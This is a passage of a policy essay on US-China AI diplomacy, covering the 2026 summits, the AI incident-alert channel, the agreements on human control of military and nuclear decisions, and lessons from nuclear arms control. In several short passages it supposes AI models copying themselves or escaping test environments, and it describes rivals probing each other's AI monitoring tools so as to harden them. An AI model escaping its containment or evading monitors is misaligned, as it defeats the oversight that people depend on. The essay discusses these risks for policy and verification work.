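Their best precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Sharing it made sense because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, and the device was simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. A reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself might meet the same two conditions, but not if it worked only on the most advanced models and explaining it required describing how they were built.

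### What have private experts agreed?

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet with private experts, and in Track 2 talks, private experts meet without officials.

The best-known Track 2 meetings on this subject are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Bucknall and colleagues note that participants at a later meeting in Venice identified verification as an area for joint work.

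These statements show that scientists from rival countries can agree on fairly specific dangers. They are weak evidence of what either government would accept, because the participants already took the dangers seriously and could not commit anyone else. It is also hard to tell whether officials listened. The main benefit is probably that scientists can settle on terms and methods before officials need them, as Pugwash scientists did with earthquake detectors.

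The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also run private talks on AI and national security since 2019. In October 2026, the state newspaper China Daily covered a discussion at Brookings in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). By then, the two governments had their own dialogue.

### From San Francisco to the nuclear statement

Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official talks to a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

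In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say they also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the leaders' statement covers only the decision. A military could comply and still use AI to sort the radar data used to tell a president whether missiles are coming, so a person might decide to use nuclear weapons because of an AI error.

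No inspections backed the statement, but it was the clearest limit on AI that the two presidents had endorsed. When Zeng told the audience at Sanders's panel that AI should make no decision about nuclear weapons, he was asking for something close to what an American president had already agreed with Xi, which makes his request look less foreign.

### The 2026 summits

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. The talks planned for September would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to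 have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the Chinese side described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

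Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 25 the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a possible way to stop disputes from escalating.

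The White House announced the official dialogue as the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a misleading name because the Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". The dialogue concerns AI in general, not just the superintelligence that Zeng and Sanders want to stop, and neither government has said that it will discuss a ban.

The two governments use different names for their dialogue on AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese announcement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements. The discrepancy is small, since the wording is otherwise nearly identical, but it shows why a claim that both sides agreed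 to something needs checking against both texts.

The incident channel has a more serious gap. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

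If a Chinese company's model broke out of its test environment and the company shut it down within an hour, American officials might expect a call, while Chinese officials might consider the matter closed. A shared definition of an incident would solve much of the problem, and it falls within the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues judged easier to share. They recommended specifying how serious an incident must be before it is reported, what information to pass on, and to whom.

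### Did the November meeting take place?

The White House had promised another exchange "by November 2026", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the date as November. On November 10, Bessent said the presidents' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

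Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, or any result on testing, by early December. The presidents met the deadline if their conversation counts as the promised exchange, but there is no public sign of a working session between specialists, which the promise may have meant.

The main reported result was an agreement on human involvement in the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC about it the day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but he also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is narrower and would allow a drone to choose and attack a single target by itself.

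Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The Chinese readout, published by Xinhua in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer still. In it, Xi urges both countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of an agreement on military decisions. Xi may well have made one, since a readout leaves much out, but until the governments publish a common text, what is known of the agreement depends on Bessent's description.

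### Does China talk because the United States is ahead?

Bessent attributes China's willingness to talk to the American lead in AI. In November he added that American companies must keep that lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. Steinhauser's call to negotiate "from a position of strength" relies on similar reasoning. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has a reason to worry about foreign warnings, because Americans would lose their bargaining power if they alone slowed down.

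A country that is behind plausibly has more to gain from talks, because it might learn something about the leader's models or persuade the leader to hold back. But according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators told their own public that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each government benefits from saying that the other needed the meeting, so neither government's account is good evidence of which one did.

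Nuclear history gives the argument only limited support. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it offered to place the technology under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had largely caught up. A country that is behind may reject limits because they would keep it behind. Beijing makes the same complaint about Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown. The American lead may help explain why China agreed to talk, but it could also make China less willing to accept a limit on its most powerful models.

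The United States would also have to offer something in return. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety. Chip controls are not up for discussion either, so the Americans have asked China for few major concessions and offered few of their own. As one would expect, the two countries have so far agreed on a channel, a dialogue and a general principle.

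### What could China gain from talking?

People who distrust the talks suspect that Beijing wants to use them to buy time. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted Xi's emphasis on "strategic stability" in May partly this way. CSIS's analysts thought he wanted to extend the trade-war truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls while China dealt with its economic problems. They were writing about the whole US-China relationship, not just AI.

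Talks about AI give China extra time only if the United States holds something back during them, and there is little sign that it has. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centers. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. American officials may have shelved other restrictions to protect the summits, and outsiders wouldn't necessarily know, but the dialogue has not required any American laboratory to slow down.

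Beijing also gets some favorable publicity. In Shenzhen, Xi could present himself as the leader who cared about human control, while Trump spoke against global rules. Refusing to meet wouldn't have prevented this, because Xi could have made the same appeal and pointed out that the Americans were absent. The publicity would do more harm if it led Americans to overlook what Chinese companies fail to do, such as publish safety results for their models. Reporters can check for such omissions while the talks continue.

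The risk of leaking knowledge is more serious and depends on the subject. Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models before release includes some topics that are safe to discuss and some that are not. Officials could agree on when a company should test, which dangers to look for, and who should see the results, without revealing much. But if they exchanged methods for getting a model to hack as well as it can, they would be sharing some of the most sensitive material in Bucknall and colleagues' survey.

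If American officials issued an incident alert that a model had escaped through a flaw in widely used software, Chinese officials would learn that such an escape was possible and could start looking for the flaw. A good alert would describe the danger and how to defend against it but leave out how the model escaped. A government could also send a false alert to frighten the other into shutting down its systems. The recipient could reduce that risk by inspecting its own computers before doing anything drastic.

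### Promises that nobody can check

Some promises need little checking because breaking them brings little benefit. China has its own reasons to keep a person in charge of its nuclear weapons, since a machine's mistake could destroy China. A spoken agreement between presidents can be useful in such a case because it assures each side that the other has thought about the danger.

A promise to stop training more powerful models is very different, because each country might gain a great deal by continuing in secret while the other stopped. Neither government could safely rely on the other's signature. Accepting inspections would be more convincing, because a government that planned to cheat would have more to lose by agreeing to them. Military AI falls somewhere in between. A commander may be tempted to let machines attack without waiting for a human, because the faster side may win, and an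 outsider examining the wreckage would struggle to tell whether a human or a machine had made the decision.

So the possibility that China may cheat is a strong objection to an unverified slowdown but a weak one to the incident channel. If China promised to report accidents and then hid one, Americans would know about as much as they would have without the channel. They would be worse off only if they had relied on it and stopped watching for accidents themselves.

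### Contact before a crisis

Supporters of talks reply that the United States and China have to set up these arrangements before they need them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the next year. An AI incident might develop faster, and the people who answer a warning would need to know who had sent it and how far to believe it.

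A link doesn't guarantee an answer, though. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The new AI channel could fail in the same way, especially if the incident embarrassed Beijing. Regular working sessions and practice alerts would make this less likely and show Americans early on whether their counterparts respond.

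Verification takes even longer to prepare. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to verify compliance. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control progress. The experiment required the rivals to let each other's scientists into some of their most secret places, years before anyone could be sure the Cold War would end.

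For AI, that kind of work would mean American and Chinese engineers trying to deceive each other's monitoring tools and then fixing the weaknesses they find. Each side would trust a tool more after trying to defeat it. People who say they will support limits on AI once those limits are verifiable therefore have a reason to support this research now, even if they want Chinese experts kept away from Congress.

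Supporters also reply that critics are attacking a one-sided slowdown that most advocates of talks don't propose. They are right about the best-known proposals. The treaty Sanders wants and the halt Xue Lan and Zeng backed would bind China too, and even Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while staying ahead.

The reply works less well for Sanders's data center moratorium, which would stop construction in the United States whatever China did. Lyman can also fairly ask what advocates of a treaty would do if China refused to sign or cheated. Some might then want the United States to slow down alone. Those who would want it to keep racing should say so, since that would address most of his worry about them.

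### Does Lyman's exception now apply?

Lyman's rule about filtering foreign influence applies only until the United States and China have to negotiate over safe AI development. By December the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Their presidents are due to meet again mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami.

Taken literally, the exception applies to at least some of these talks, because the two governments are negotiating a shared procedure for reporting AI accidents, which is part of safe development. Lyman could answer that exchanging views isn't the kind of negotiation he meant, and that nobody has yet proposed a limit on powerful models. That describes the talks fairly, but reading the exception so narrowly would keep his rule in force much longer than his wording suggests, possibly until the most important decisions had already been made.

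He could also say that the exception was always for officials, and that a Chinese professor on a Senate platform is still trying to influence Americans. This version is more sensible and matches Bessent's behavior. But it makes the start of negotiations irrelevant to the panel, because if Xue's advice was a danger to American opinion in April, it would still be one in December.

The danger may grow once governments start to bargain. A rival that wants a better deal has more reason to stir up public pressure on the other side's negotiators, as Moscow tried to do during the nuclear freeze campaign. Congress also has more need to hear the rival's experts then, because it may have to approve the agreement the president negotiates and can't judge it from one side's account. Lyman's cutoff date doesn't help with either problem.
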